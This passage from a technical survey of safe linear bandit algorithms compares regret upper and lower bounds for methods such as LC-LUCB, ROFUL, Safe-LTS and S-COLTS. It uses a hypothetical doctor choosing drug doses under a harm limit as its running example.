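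However, comparing two problems, as for the square-root benchmark, gives a lower bound of order T^(2/3) on regret in the doctor's example. Suppose the adjustments satisfy |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, the harm limit is 0.4, and the noise is standard normal. In Problem 1, θ = (0.8, 0.4). The best adjustment is (1, 0), with a benefit of 0.8 and a harm of exactly 0.4. In Problem 2, θ = (0.8, 0.4 + ε). The adjustment (1, 0) is now slightly too harmful, and x₁ must not exceed 0.4/(0.4 + ε).

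The doctor can tell the problems apart only by adjusting drug 2. In Problem 1, adjusting it by x₂ loses at least 0.4|x₂|, because the doctor must give at least that much less of drug 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of that patient's result under the two problems is ε²x₂²/2, which is at most 1.25ε² times the loss. Over the whole run, the divergence is therefore at most 1.25ε²R, where R is the expected regret in Problem 1.

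Now consider the probability that a doctor facing Problem 1 ever exceeds Problem 2's limit on x₁.

- If it is at most 1/2, then with probability at least 1/2 every patient stays within the stricter limit. Each of them loses at least 0.4ε/(0.4 + ε), which is nearly ε, so R is at least about εT/2.
- If it is more than 1/2, the data must distinguish the problems, because the same probability in Problem 2 can be at most δ = 0.05. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is then at least 2 × 0.45² = 0.405, so R is at least 0.324/ε².

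Setting ε = 0.865/T^(1/3) makes both limits at least 0.42 · T^(2/3) when T is a million or more. With a million patients, any algorithm that satisfies the constraint with probability 0.95 in both problems therefore has expected regret of at least 4,200 in Problem 1. Safe-LUCB's exponent is the best possible in its general model, so a better algorithm could improve only the constants and logarithmic factors.

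The bound depends on B and on the zero slack. If B were a multiple of the identity matrix, each adjustment's harm would be proportional to its benefit, so trying it would reveal both. The bound would also fail if the doctor could measure harm. Every patient on a nearly full adjustment of drug 1 would then provide a noisy measurement of θ₂ with almost no loss of benefit, so the doctor could detect an ε of order 1/√T without adjusting drug 2.

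## How can a learner be safe in every round and keep square-root regret?

When the learner can measure costs, every patient on a safe dose provides some information about which larger doses are safe. Plain UCB doesn't use this information in the stalling example, where the provably safe tenth of a dose of drug B looks worse than drug A. Several algorithms correct this and have regret of order √T without needing a separate exploration phase or slack at the optimum. They differ in how they make the learner try B and in how much computation each round takes.

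### Enlarging the exploration bonus

LC-LUCB (Linear Constraint Linear UCB), which Pacchiano and colleagues introduced, is plain safe UCB with the confidence widths multiplied by constants. In each round it plays the action with the largest index

⟨a, θ̂_t⟩ + α_r β_t w_t(a)

among the actions whose estimated cost plus α_c confidence widths is at most τ. Both constants are at least 1. With α_c = 1, the second condition is the usual test for provable safety. Raising α_r does not weaken that test. It only makes the learner keener to try actions with uncertain rewards.

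The regret proof needs optimism, meaning that the index of the chosen action is at least r_best. Let r_0 and c_0 be the reward and cost of the starting action, and let mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that optimism holds whenever

(1 + α_c)(1 − r_0) ≤ (τ − c_0)(α_r − 1).

Suppose all the confidence intervals hold. If the best safe action a_best is provably safe, the learner could have chosen it. The index of a_best is at least r_best, so the index of the action the learner did choose is also at least r_best.

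If a_best is not provably safe, let m = τ − c_0 be the starting margin and w the cost width at the optimum. By the shrinking calculation, with α_c widths in the safety test instead of one, the learner can safely go a fraction

γ = m / (m + (1 + α_c)w)

of the way from the starting action to a_best. Call the resulting action z. It has lost (1 − γ)(r_best − r_0) of the best reward. Its estimated reward is at most one width too low, so the enlarged bonus leaves at least α_r − 1 widths to make up for this loss. The width at z is at least γw, which gives

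index of z ≥ r_best − (1 − γ)(r_best − r_0) + γ(α_r − 1)w.

(If the starting action is zero, the width at z is exactly γw. Otherwise, LC-LUCB uses the known cost c_0 and estimates costs only in directions perpendicular to the starting action. The perpendicular part of z is γ times that of a_best, and the width of this part alone never exceeds the full width at z.)

The bonus covers the loss if (α_r − 1)w is at least (r_best − r_0)(1 − γ)/γ. The formula for γ makes (1 − γ)/γ equal to (1 + α_c)w/m. The width w is then a factor on both sides and cancels, leaving

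(1 + α_c)(r_best − r_0) ≤ (τ − c_0)(α_r − 1).

Since r_best is at most 1, the condition of Pacchiano and colleagues implies this one. The learner chose the provably safe action with the largest index, so that action's index is at least z's index, which is at least r_best.

Because w cancels, the same constant works in every round, and the proof does not depend on the width at the optimum shrinking. For example, with a starting margin of 0.2, a starting reward of 0.3, a best reward of 0.9 and α_c = 1, the last inequality requires α_r to be at least 7. At α_r = 7, the loss and the bonus are equal at every width.

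| Cost width w | Fraction kept | Reward lost by shortening | Extra bonus, 6γw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 0.029 | 0.029 |

A learner that knows only that rewards are at most 1 would need α_r = 8.

In the stalling example, the starting action has no benefit or harm and the limit is 0.1, so α_r must be 1 + 2/0.1 = 21. A tenth of a dose of B then has an index of 0.1 × 21 = 2.1, compared with 0.5 for drug A, so the doctor tries B. If the doctor knew that the best benefit was 0.6, a factor of 13 would be enough.

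### What the larger bonus costs

The index exceeds the estimated reward by α_r widths, and the estimate may itself be one width too high. The loss in each round is therefore at most (1 + α_r)β_t w_t(a_t). With λ = L = 1, the elliptical potential lemma gives

R(T) ≤ (1 + α_r) β_T √(2dT ln(1 + T/d)).

Pacchiano and colleagues have α_r in place of 1 + α_r, which leaves out the error in the estimate. Hutchinson and colleagues include it in their analysis of a similar algorithm, and the order is the same either way. For α_c = 1 and the smallest α_r that the condition allows, the bound is the one for OFUL multiplied by

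1 + (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0).

Regret is of order (1 + (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0)) · d√T, up to logarithmic factors. The factor in parentheses is smaller when the starting action has a high reward r_0 and a low cost c_0.

For two drugs, a million patients, a harm limit of 0.4 and a starting action of zero, the factor is 3.5 and the regret bound is about 79,500. Safe-LUCB's bound was 281,000 with the same limit and zero slack, but in its model the doctor cannot measure harm.

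In the stalling example, the factor is 11 and the bound is about 250,000. Plain UCB loses only 100,000 by giving drug A to everyone, so the guarantee is better than stalling only in runs longer than about 7.5 million patients. LC-LUCB should do much better than its bound. If the doctor already knows A's benefit precisely enough, B's index stays above A's, and the doctor always gives the largest provably safe dose of B. This policy would lose about 26,000 after a million patients, by the same rough calculation that gave 4,600 after 22,000.

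The same proof works for several constraints at once, such as separate limits on liver and heart damage. The starting margin is then the smallest of the individual margins, because the shortened action must satisfy every constraint. The action set can also change from round to round, provided every set is star-shaped around the starting action.

The learner needs only lower bounds on the starting action's reward and margin to choose α_r, because the condition is an inequality. In the stalling example, a doctor who knows only that the margin is at least 0.05 could use α_r = 41, which would keep the regret guarantee but nearly double the bound.

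### Choosing a direction, then scaling back

LC-LUCB enlarges the bonus of every action for the whole run, even when an action is obviously safe. Suppose the doctor knows that A is harmless and that B has a benefit of 0.6 at its best safe dose, but has no data on A's benefit, which is 0.5. With a radius of 1 and accurate estimates, ordinary UCB stops giving A once A's width is below 0.1, after about 100 patients and a loss of 10. With the bonus 21 times larger, A's width has to fall below 0.1/21, which takes about 44,000 patients and results in a loss of about 4,400.

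ROFUL (Restrained Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty for Linear bandits), by Hutchinson and colleagues, avoids the fixed factor. Its starting action is zero, which has zero cost, so the starting margin equals the threshold b. Like OSOCO, the algorithm for online convex optimisation with √T regret, ROFUL picks a target from the actions that could still be safe, then takes the longest provably safe step towards it. ROFUL targets whichever of these actions has the highest optimistic reward.

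ROFUL never scales a target below length b/S_a, where S_a is a known upper bound on the length of the cost vector μ, because actions of that length or shorter are certain to be safe.

In the stalling example, the harm of a full dose of B could be as low as −1 given the doctor's data, so the dose could be safe. Its optimistic benefit is 1, which beats A's 0.5. ROFUL therefore makes a full dose of B the target, and the patient receives a tenth of it. If the doctor later correctly estimates B's harm as 0.1 and its benefit as 0.6, each with a width of 0.1, the target is still the full dose, but the patient receives half of it. ROFUL compares drugs by the doses it might eventually be able to give, rather than by the doses it can give today, as plain UCB does.

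### Why scaling back costs little

Let ã be the target and a = γã the action that ROFUL plays. The round's loss splits into

[r_best − r(ã)] + [r(ã) − r(a)].

The first part compares the target with the best safe action. While the intervals hold, a_best is among the possibly safe actions, so the target's optimistic reward is at least r_best. As in the proof for OFUL, the first part is then at most twice the target's confidence width. The elliptical potential lemma applies to the width at a, not at the target ã. Width is proportional to length, so the width at ã is 1/γ times the width at a. Since no action is longer than 1 and ROFUL never scales the target by less than b/S_a, 1/γ is at most S_a/b.

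The second part is the loss from scaling back, (1 − γ)r(ã). As with OSOCO, 1 − γ is at most 2/b times the confidence width at a. The target's reward is at most ‖θ‖, the length of θ. Adding the two parts gives a loss of at most

2 · (S_a + ‖θ‖)/b · β_t w_t(a).

This involves only the width at the action that ROFUL plays, so summing as before gives

R(T) ≤ 2 · (S_a + ‖θ‖)/b · β_T √(2dT ln(1 + T/(λd))),

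which is of order d√T/b up to logarithms. For the two drugs with θ = (0.8, 0.5), S_a = 1 and a harm limit of 0.4, the bound is about 110,000 for a million patients. LC-LUCB's 79,500 is lower, so ROFUL's advantage is not a better guarantee on every problem.

To compare the two approaches on equal terms, Hutchinson and colleagues adapt the enlarged bonus to their setting and call the result GenOP. It multiplies the reward width by 1 + 2S_θ/b, where S_θ is a known upper limit on the length of θ. ROFUL has the smaller bound when

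S_θ − ‖θ‖ > S_a − b.

The left side is large when the doctor's prior limit on the benefit is far too high. GenOP has to build that limit into its bonus before the run starts, while ROFUL's scaling depends on the current estimates.

### The simulations with large and small thresholds

Hutchinson and colleagues tested ROFUL and GenOP on random two-dimensional problems with ten available directions and noise of standard deviation 0.1, running 30 trials per setting. They gave both algorithms only an upper bound of √2 on the lengths of θ and μ. With b drawn uniformly between 0.25 and 1 and runs of 50,000 rounds, ROFUL had lower average regret. With b between 0.05 and 0.25 and runs of 100,000 rounds, the averages were similar, and GenOP's regret varied less from trial to trial.

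Since S_a and S_θ are equal here, ROFUL has the better bound exactly when ‖θ‖ is less than b. The average length of θ in these problems is about 0.77, so for a typical θ, ROFUL's bound is better only in the top third of the large-b range. Yet ROFUL performs better on average over that whole range, which suggests that adapting to the data has benefits the bounds do not measure.

The result for small b is more surprising, because GenOP's factor grows from about 12 at b = 0.25 to about 58 at b = 0.05, which should cause a lot of unnecessary exploration. But ROFUL also explores more when b is small, because it may choose targets in directions where the possible limit is far beyond the true one, and then play only a small fraction of each target. The ten directions in these problems also share two unknown numbers, so exploring one direction gives information about the others, and excess exploration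 is less wasteful than it was for the unrelated drugs A and B.

### When one direction is clearly best

In ordinary linear bandits, regret is logarithmic when there is a gap in reward between the best action and every other action the learner might play. No such gap exists when the safe limit is unknown, because the learner plays many actions in the same direction with slightly different lengths. Hutchinson and colleagues define Δ as the gap between the best safe action and the best safe action in any other direction. If the best safe dose of B has a benefit of 0.6 and the best safe dose of A has a benefit of 0.5, then Δ = 0.1, however uncertain the doctor is about the right dose of B.

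To count how often ROFUL chooses a wrong direction, they imagine lengthening or shortening the target to the true safe limit. In the right direction, this gives the best safe action and no loss. In any other direction, the loss is at least Δ. The argument for ROFUL's regret limits this loss to 4S/b times the confidence width at the action played, where S is the larger of S_a and S_θ. Each nonzero loss is also at most its square divided by Δ, and the elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the squares. The number of wrong choices is therefore at most

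N_wrong = 32 S² β_T² d ln(1 + T/(λd)) / (b²Δ²).

PD-ROFUL (problem-dependent ROFUL) runs ROFUL until it has played a single direction more than N_wrong times. That direction must be the best one, since ROFUL cannot have made so many wrong choices. PD-ROFUL then restarts with only that direction available and looks for the largest safe step along it. The first phase lasts at most about 2N_wrong rounds, and total regret is of order

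d²/(b²Δ) + √T/b,

up to logarithms. The number of dimensions no longer multiplies √T, so in a very long run a problem with 50 drugs costs little more than a problem with one. The √T term remains because the learner still has to find the safe limit in the chosen direction.

The first phase can be very long. With two drugs, a million patients, b = 0.4, Δ = 0.1 and the usual noise settings, N_wrong is about 1.3 million, so the doctor would never reach the second phase. The algorithm also needs to know Δ in advance. The same analysis applies to GenOP, so this improvement comes from the structure of the problem rather than from ROFUL.

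If the action set consists of finitely many segments from zero, the learner can reduce the dependence on d without any gap. For example, a doctor might choose among k drugs that must not be combined. A confidence interval for a full dose also covers every smaller dose, so the learner needs only k intervals instead of an ellipsoid that covers all directions at once. Safe-PE (Safe Phased Elimination), also by Hutchinson and colleagues, uses these intervals in phases that double in length. During each phase, it plays the remaining action with the largest confidence width. At the end of the phase, it discards directions with low estimated reward and extends the others as far as it can prove safe.

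Safe-PE's regret is of order √(dT)/b², with k appearing only in logarithms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this improves on ROFUL's d√T/b when b is larger than about 1/√d. Safe-PE's bound also assumes that the noise is independent across rounds. However, ROFUL had clearly lower regret in a simulation with ten separate directions and b = 0.5. The simulation ran only three trials on one problem, but elimination algorithms often have higher regret than UCB in practice despite better bounds, because they keep exploring every remaining direction until the end of a phase.

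### Sampling instead of maximising

All the UCB methods so far maximise an index that includes a confidence width. This is easy if the action set consists of a few segments. The learner shortens each segment to its provably safe part and compares the index at the ends, as Pacchiano and colleagues show for LC-LUCB. This works because the index is convex, so its maximum on a segment is at one of the ends. In the stalling example, the learner checks three actions. For a general convex set, maximising the index is as hard as in OFUL, where it is NP-hard.

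Safe-LTS (Safe Linear Thompson Sampling), which Moradipari and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the bonus with a random draw. In each round it computes

θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) η_t,

where η_t is a random vector, and plays the provably safe action with the highest reward under θ̃_t. The matrix V_t^(−1/2) makes the draw vary most in directions that the learner has explored least. The objective is now linear in the action, so for a convex action set the learner only has to solve an ordinary convex problem.

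A random draw cannot be optimistic every time, but the regret proof needs it only with some fixed probability p. Suppose that the starting action is zero with zero cost. The learner can safely play a_best divided by 1 + 2w/τ, where w is its confidence width. The draw is optimistic if this shortened action has a sampled reward of at least r_best, or equivalently if the sampled reward of a_best is at least r_best(1 + 2w/τ). The sampled reward of a_best is at least r_best − w plus w times the component of η_t in one particular direction. So the draw is optimistic whenever that component is at least

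1 + 2r_best/τ.

The w cancels, as it does for LC-LUCB. Moradipari and colleagues replace r_best with the known bound LS, where L is the largest length of an action and S is the largest length of θ. The noise must therefore exceed 1 + 2LS/τ in any given direction with probability at least p, whereas without a safety constraint it would only have to exceed 1.

In the stalling example, the required level is again 21. A doctor using Safe-LTS tries B when a tenth of its sampled benefit exceeds 0.5, so the noise must exceed 5. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 5 for about one in 3.5 million patients. With a standard deviation of 21, it exceeds 5 for about 41% of them.

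The drawback is a larger regret bound. A random vector in d dimensions that is large enough in any given direction is about √d times longer overall. The sampled reward at the action played can therefore be wrong by √d times as much as in LC-LUCB. The bound is of order d^(3/2)√T up to logarithms, the same as for Thompson sampling without a safety constraint, except that the constant grows like 1/τ.

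### How sampling compares in simulations

Moradipari and colleagues tested Safe-LTS over 10,000 rounds on a four-dimensional cube with noise of 0.1. Averaged over 20 problems, its regret grew about as fast as that of a Thompson sampling algorithm that already knew the safe set. Steadily reducing the noise level to zero over the run lowered regret further. This fits the idea that the learner needs less extra exploration once it knows most of the safe set, but they have no proof for the modified version.

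They also compared it with plain safe UCB and with a UCB method whose confidence ellipsoid they enlarged by 1 + 2LS/τ. Safe-LTS always beat the plain version. The enlarged version beat Safe-LTS on many problems, but on one problem they chose, its regret did not appear to grow like √T. Hutchinson and colleagues later proved a √T bound for an enlarged bonus of this kind. The two results are compatible because regret can grow almost linearly for 10,000 rounds and still satisfy a √T bound with a large constant.

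Pacchiano and colleagues found that LC-LUCB did better than Safe-LTS in all their tests, each averaged over 10 runs. One set of tests used ten segments in ten dimensions, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the problem got harder for both algorithms as the threshold fell. The other set used random problems on the unit ball in five and ten dimensions. To run LC-LUCB there, they had to replace the ball with a finite collection of random segments. This avoids the hard optimisation that is the main reason to prefer a sampling algorithm such as Safe-LTS.

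### Sampling the constraints as well

Safe-LTS still has to optimise over the provably safe set. Each constraint has the form ⟨a, μ̂_t⟩ + β_t w_t(a) ≤ τ, where the width w_t(a) is the square root of a quadratic expression in a. This is a second-order conic constraint, and Gangrade and Saligrama note that such constraints often make a problem ten times slower to solve than linear ones. The constraints also become harder to handle as the run goes on, because a learner with low regret collects most of its data in one direction, which makes V_t ill-conditioned.

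S-COLTS (Scaling Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling) removes the conic constraints by sampling the cost vectors as well as the reward. It finds the best action for these samples, which involves only linear constraints. This target may be unsafe, so S-COLTS moves it back towards the starting action until it is provably safe. Finding how far to move it is a simple one-dimensional problem. S-COLTS follows the same plan as ROFUL, but with a random draw in place of the two optimistic choices.

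The draw has to make the best safe action look good enough and safe enough at the same time. With m constraints, independent draws would need m + 1 separate pieces of luck. Gangrade and Saligrama instead draw one random vector ζ_t and use it for everything:

θ̃_t = θ̂_t + ω_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ_t and μ̃_t = μ̂_t − ω_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ_t for each cost vector,

where ω_t is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid. If ζ_t raises the sampled reward of a_best by at least one width, it lowers each of its sampled costs by at least one width as well. Since each estimate is at most one width from the truth, a_best then satisfies all the sampled constraints and has a sampled reward of at least r_best.

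Gangrade and Saligrama draw ζ_t uniformly from a sphere of radius √(3d), so this happens with probability at least about 28%. Independent draws from the same sphere would succeed together with probability only about 0.6% for three constraints in high dimensions. In their simple experiments, independent draws also led the algorithm to choose useful, underexplored targets less often as m grew, although this rate fell more slowly than the probability of joint success.

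The stalling example shows how S-COLTS differs from Safe-LTS. Suppose the radius is 1 and the estimates for B are both zero. If the relevant component of ζ_t is 0.8, a full dose of B has a sampled benefit of 0.8 and a sampled harm of −0.8. The target is a full dose of B, and the patient receives a tenth of that dose. The same happens whenever the component is above 0.5, which is the case for about 43% of patients when d = 2. S-COLTS does not need noise 21 times larger, because it compares full doses before scaling them back.

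The regret proof has to deal with rounds in which the draw was unlucky. Gangrade and Saligrama compare each such round with the last one in which the target's loss was no greater than its uncertainty. Those rounds occur with at least a constant probability, so the waits between them are short on average. Regret is at most of order

(1 + (r_best − r_0)/(τ − c_0)) · d^(3/2)√T + d²(r_best − r_0)/(τ − c_0)²,

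up to logarithms, where τ − c_0 is the smallest margin if there are several constraints. The second term covers rounds in which S-COLTS plays the starting action to learn about its cost. The algorithm first repeats that action until it knows the margin to within a factor of two. Later, it returns to it whenever the starting action's own cost is too uncertain for the sampled constraints to be reliable.

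For practical use, Gangrade and Saligrama recommend drawing ζ_t from a sphere of radius 1, and report that this works well in their simulations. The smaller noise does not affect safety, because the scaling step tests every action against the full confidence interval. But no component of a vector of length 1 exceeds 1, so the lucky event in the proof almost never happens, and the regret bound no longer applies.

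### Regret against computation

UCB achieves its smaller power of d with little computation only when the action set is made of a moderate number of segments. On a general convex set, the learner can enclose the reward ellipsoid in a diamond, as for OFUL. It then solves 2d conic problems per round, and its regret rises to order d^(3/2)√T, the same as for sampling. With ten drugs, the relaxed UCB method solves 20 conic problems per round, Safe-LTS solves one, and S-COLTS solves one linear problem. If a conic problem takes ten times as long as a linear one, their computing times are roughly in the ratio 200 to 10 to 1.

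The regret bounds in the table omit logarithmic factors. The results for ROFUL, PD-ROFUL, Safe-PE and Safe-LTS assume that the starting action is zero and has zero cost. All six algorithms satisfy the constraint in every round with high probability.

| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Order of regret | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-LUCB | Star-shaped set | (1 + (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0)) · d√T | Two candidates per segment; NP-hard for general convex sets |
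| ROFUL | Star-shaped set | d√T/τ | Two candidates per segment; NP-hard for general convex sets |
| PD-ROFUL | As for ROFUL, with a known gap Δ between directions | d²/(τ²Δ) + √T/τ | As for ROFUL, then a single segment |
| Safe-PE | Finitely many segments, independent noise | √(dT)/τ² | One width per remaining segment |
| Safe-LTS | Convex set | d^(3/2)√T/τ | One problem with conic constraints |
| S-COLTS | Convex set | (1 + (r_best − r_0)/(τ − c_0)) · d^(3/2)√T + d²(r_best − r_0)/(τ − c_0)² | One problem with linear constraints |

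## What is the least that safety must cost?

LC-LUCB's regret bound is OFUL's bound multiplied by 1 + (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0). A better algorithm might remove this factor, or restore the logarithmic regret that UCB has on easy problems without a constraint. Lower bounds show how much improvement is possible in the growth of regret with T, the factor from the starting margin τ − c_0, and the loss of fast rates on easy problems.

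A safety constraint need not change the worst-case growth rate of regret when the learner can measure costs. LC-LUCB matches, up to logarithmic factors, the square-root benchmark that already applies to learners without a constraint. To see how much regret safety adds, we have to look at problems that would be trivial without the constraint.

### One drug with a known benefit

In the earlier example of a single drug with a harm limit of τ = 0.4, suppose the doctor knows that the mean benefit of a dose x is x. The doctor would have no regret giving everyone the full dose if there were no limit, but because of the limit, the doctor has to learn μ, the mean harm per unit of dose.

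In Problem 1, μ = 0.8 and the best safe dose is 0.5. In Problem 2, μ = 0.8 + ε, so the largest safe dose is 0.4/(0.8 + ε), a stricter limit slightly below 0.5. A doctor who must be safe with probability 0.95 in both problems can exceed the stricter limit in Problem 2 with probability at most 0.05.

Let the harm readings have normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. Until the doctor first exceeds the stricter limit, every dose is below 0.5, so the mean readings in the two problems differ by at most 0.5ε per patient. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is then at most (0.5ε)²/(2 × 0.1²) = 12.5ε² per patient, or 12.5ε²T over the run. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of ever exceeding the stricter limit differs between the problems by at most 2.5ε√T.

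If ε = 0.18/√T, this difference is at most 0.45. A doctor facing Problem 1 therefore keeps every patient within the stricter limit with probability at least 1/2. In that case, each patient loses at least 0.5ε/(0.8 + ε), which is about 0.11/√T, so the total regret is at least about 0.11√T, or 112 for a million patients.

The policy of always giving the largest provably safe dose had a regret bound of 9√T for this drug. The two bounds differ by a factor of about 80, but both grow as √T.

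The result is stronger than the square-root benchmark in that Problem 1 stays the same for every T and only the alternative changes, whereas the benchmark needs a different hard problem for each T. A strictly safe doctor therefore has regret of order √T on this one drug, however long the run.

The minimum regret grows only slowly as the required certainty about safety increases. To show this, we can replace Pinsker's inequality with one that Pacchiano and colleagues use in their lower bound. If an event has probability at least 1/2 in one problem and at most δ in the other, the divergence must be at least ½ ln(1/(4δ)). The minimum regret is then proportional to √(ln(1/(4δ))). For a million patients, it is about 159 when δ = 0.05 and 440 when δ = 10⁻⁶, which allows the doctor to give an unsafe dose in at most one run in a million.

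The argument depends on the best safe dose being exactly at the harm limit. If μ were 0.3, even the full dose would be safe, with a slack of 0.1. By the earlier calculation, the upper bound on μ would fall below 0.4 within about 5,100 patients. The doctor could then give every later patient the full dose, with no further regret.

### How the starting margin enters

The same proof works on any segment from a starting action to a best safe action whose cost is exactly τ. If the noise in the cost readings has standard deviation σ, then in a long run regret is at least about

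0.9σ · (r_best − r_0)/(τ − c_0) · √T

with probability at least 1/2. For the single drug, the reward gap of 0.5 divided by the margin of 0.4 is 1.25, which gives 0.09 × 1.25 × 1,000 = 112 again.

The margin appears because it determines how much benefit the learner gives up for a given uncertainty about cost. To stay safe in both problems, the learner can move at most a fraction margin/(margin + ε) of the way to the best action. The shrinking calculation gave the same fraction, with twice the cost width in place of ε. LC-LUCB's proof therefore does not greatly exaggerate the effect of a small margin.

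Pacchiano and colleagues published a lower bound in which the margin enters differently. For any algorithm, they prove that some problem causes regret of at least

max( d√T/(8e²), (1 − r_0)/(21(τ − c_0)²) ),

provided that T is at least d − 1 and at least 168e/(1 − r_0) times this maximum.

The first expression is the ordinary lower bound for linear bandits, which holds even without a safety constraint. The second comes from a problem in which each action is a set of weights, summing to 1, on several treatments. An action's mean benefit and harm are the weighted averages of the treatments' means. The main treatments are listed below for r_0 = 0.5, τ = 0.4 and a starting margin of 0.1.

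| Treatment | Mean benefit | Mean harm in Problem 1 | Mean harm in Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting treatment | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Strong | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weak | 0.43 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Uncertain | 0.71 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In Problem 1, the best safe mixture is two thirds of the starting treatment and one third of the strong one, with a benefit of 0.67. In Problem 2, the uncertain treatment should replace the starting treatment in this mixture, which raises the benefit to 0.81. (The published proof takes the uncertain treatment alone as the optimum in Problem 2, but the lower bound also holds with the better mixture.)

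A learner with low regret in both problems must determine how harmful the uncertain treatment is. The two possible values differ by three times the starting margin, so this requires placing a total weight of order 1/(τ − c_0)² on the treatment. In Problem 1, each unit of that weight loses at least 0.29 in benefit, because it takes up part of the harm allowance that would produce more benefit if used for the strong treatment. Multiplying the required weight by this loss gives the second expression in the bound, up to the constant.

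The starting margin therefore appears in a separate term of the maximum, whereas in LC-LUCB's upper bound it multiplies √T. With a fixed margin and a long enough run, the lower bound reduces to the unconstrained d√T. Chen and colleagues credit Pacchiano and colleagues with showing that the inverse dependence on the size of the safe region is necessary. The theorem shows that a small margin must add some regret, but not that the added regret keeps growing with T.

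The argument for a single segment does show this. The table compares the two lower bounds in two dimensions over a million rounds, with standard normal noise, a starting reward of 0.5 and a best reward of 1.

| Starting margin | Bound of Pacchiano and colleagues | Bound from one segment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34 | 1,120 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 4,460 |
| 0.01 | 238 | 41,300 |
| 0.005 | 952 | 76,300 |

The bound from one segment also has the better order whenever the theorem's second term is the larger one. The theorem then requires T to be at least about 22/(τ − c_0)², so √T/(τ − c_0) is larger than 1/(τ − c_0)². Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether their theorem's quadratic dependence on the margin is optimal.

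For a fixed number of dimensions, the upper and lower bounds now match up to constants and logarithms, but they combine the dimension and the margin differently. Suppose d = 10 and (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0) = 5. Ignoring constants, the lower bounds give only the larger of 10√T and 5√T, while LC-LUCB's upper bound is of order 60√T. These arguments do not show whether regret in many dimensions must grow with the product of d and (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0).

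Regret must grow linearly if the starting margin is too small for the number of rounds. With standard normal noise and a million rounds, ε is 0.0009. If the starting margin is also 0.0009, the learner on the segment can go only halfway to the best action, so it loses half of the possible improvement in every round. A safe exploration method can hardly help this learner, and a safer starting action would help more than a better algorithm.

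### When a safer action exists

On the segment, the starting action is also the safest action, but this is not true of every problem. Current practice might have a benefit of 0.5 and a margin of only 0.01, while giving no drug has no benefit but a margin of 0.4. For LC-LUCB, the ratio (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0) is 50 if the doctor starts from current practice and 2.5 from no drug. If the doctor knows that both are safe and the action set is star-shaped around both, starting from no drug gives a much better guarantee, despite its lower reward.

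The learner may not know at the beginning which action is safest. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) studies this situation in Markov decision processes, where each action also affects the state in which the learner acts next. The losses can change arbitrarily between episodes, and the learner's policy must satisfy the constraint in every episode. Let m be the margin of the starting policy and M the largest margin of any policy. The lower bound on regret is of order

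√T/M + 1/(mM),

and the paper's upper bound matches it in T, m and M up to logarithms.

With m = 0.01, M = 0.4 and a million episodes, √T/M is 2,500 and 1/(mM) is 250. If √T were divided by the starting margin m instead of M, the first figure would be 100,000. In this setting, a small starting margin causes a one-off loss while the learner finds a safer policy, and the largest margin determines the long-run regret. These rates are for a different model from LC-LUCB's, but they suggest that LC-LUCB's factor may not need to depend on the starting margin when the action set contains a safer action.

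On a single segment whose starting action is the safest, M equals m and the learner does not have that option. The same holds for the second term in Pacchiano and colleagues' theorem, because none of their treatments is safer than the starting one.

### Why easy problems lose logarithmic regret

OFUL's logarithmic regret on a polytope requires a reward gap between the best corner and the others, and exact knowledge of where the corners are. When the constraint is unknown, the learner has to estimate the corners. In the dose example, the best dose is the one at which harm reaches 0.4, and after t patients the doctor knows it only to within about 1/√t. A doctor who is certain that the best dose is near 0.5 still has to choose between 0.499 and 0.501. The doctor's errors shrink but never reach zero, and their sum over T patients grows like √T.

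PD-ROFUL's bound also has a √T term, and the lower bound for one drug shows that no strictly safe algorithm can avoid this term when the constraint binds.

Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2024) proved in *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* that, even when violations are allowed, for every algorithm there is an easy problem on which either regret or total violation is of order √T. Regret here counts only positive shortfalls.

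They call a problem "easy" when every wrong corner is clearly bad, either because its reward is much too low or because it violates the constraint by a wide margin. The example in Chen and colleagues' preprint of this work is to maximise x between 0 and 1 subject to ax ≤ 1/4, where a is slightly above or slightly below 1/2. The best corner is close to 1/2. The other corners are 0, which loses at least 0.4 in reward, and 1, which exceeds the threshold by at least 1/8. A learner who had to choose among the three exact points would soon identify the best one.

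The proof can use the doctor's two problems and split the doses at the midpoint between 0.5 and the stricter limit. Any dose below the midpoint loses at least about 0.31ε in Problem 1, and any dose above it exceeds the harm limit by at least about 0.25ε in Problem 2.

The doctor may now give unsafe doses, up to the full dose of 1. These provide more information, so the divergence over the run can reach 50ε²T. With ε = 0.1/√T, the probability that a given patient's dose is below the halfway point still differs by at most 1/2 between the problems. So in every round, the probability of too low a dose in Problem 1 and the probability of too high a dose in Problem 2 sum to at least 1/2.

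Over all T rounds, either the expected regret in Problem 1 or the expected total violation in Problem 2 is at least about 0.007√T. This is only 7 for a million patients, so the bound is useful in practice for its √T growth rate rather than its size.

The lower bound applies to the larger of regret and total violation, so an algorithm can still keep one of them small. A strictly safe learner has zero total violation and regret of order √T. Gangrade and colleagues also analyse an algorithm, DOSS, with regret of order log²T and total violation of order √T. Allowing small violations does not, in general, reduce regret below order √T. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* cites a lower bound of order √T/M for algorithms whose total violation grows more slowly than √T.

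### Feedback from a quantum circuit

All of these √T terms come from ordinary sampling, where averaging n readings gives an error of about 1/√n. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026) examines how much regret safety adds when the learner can estimate means faster.

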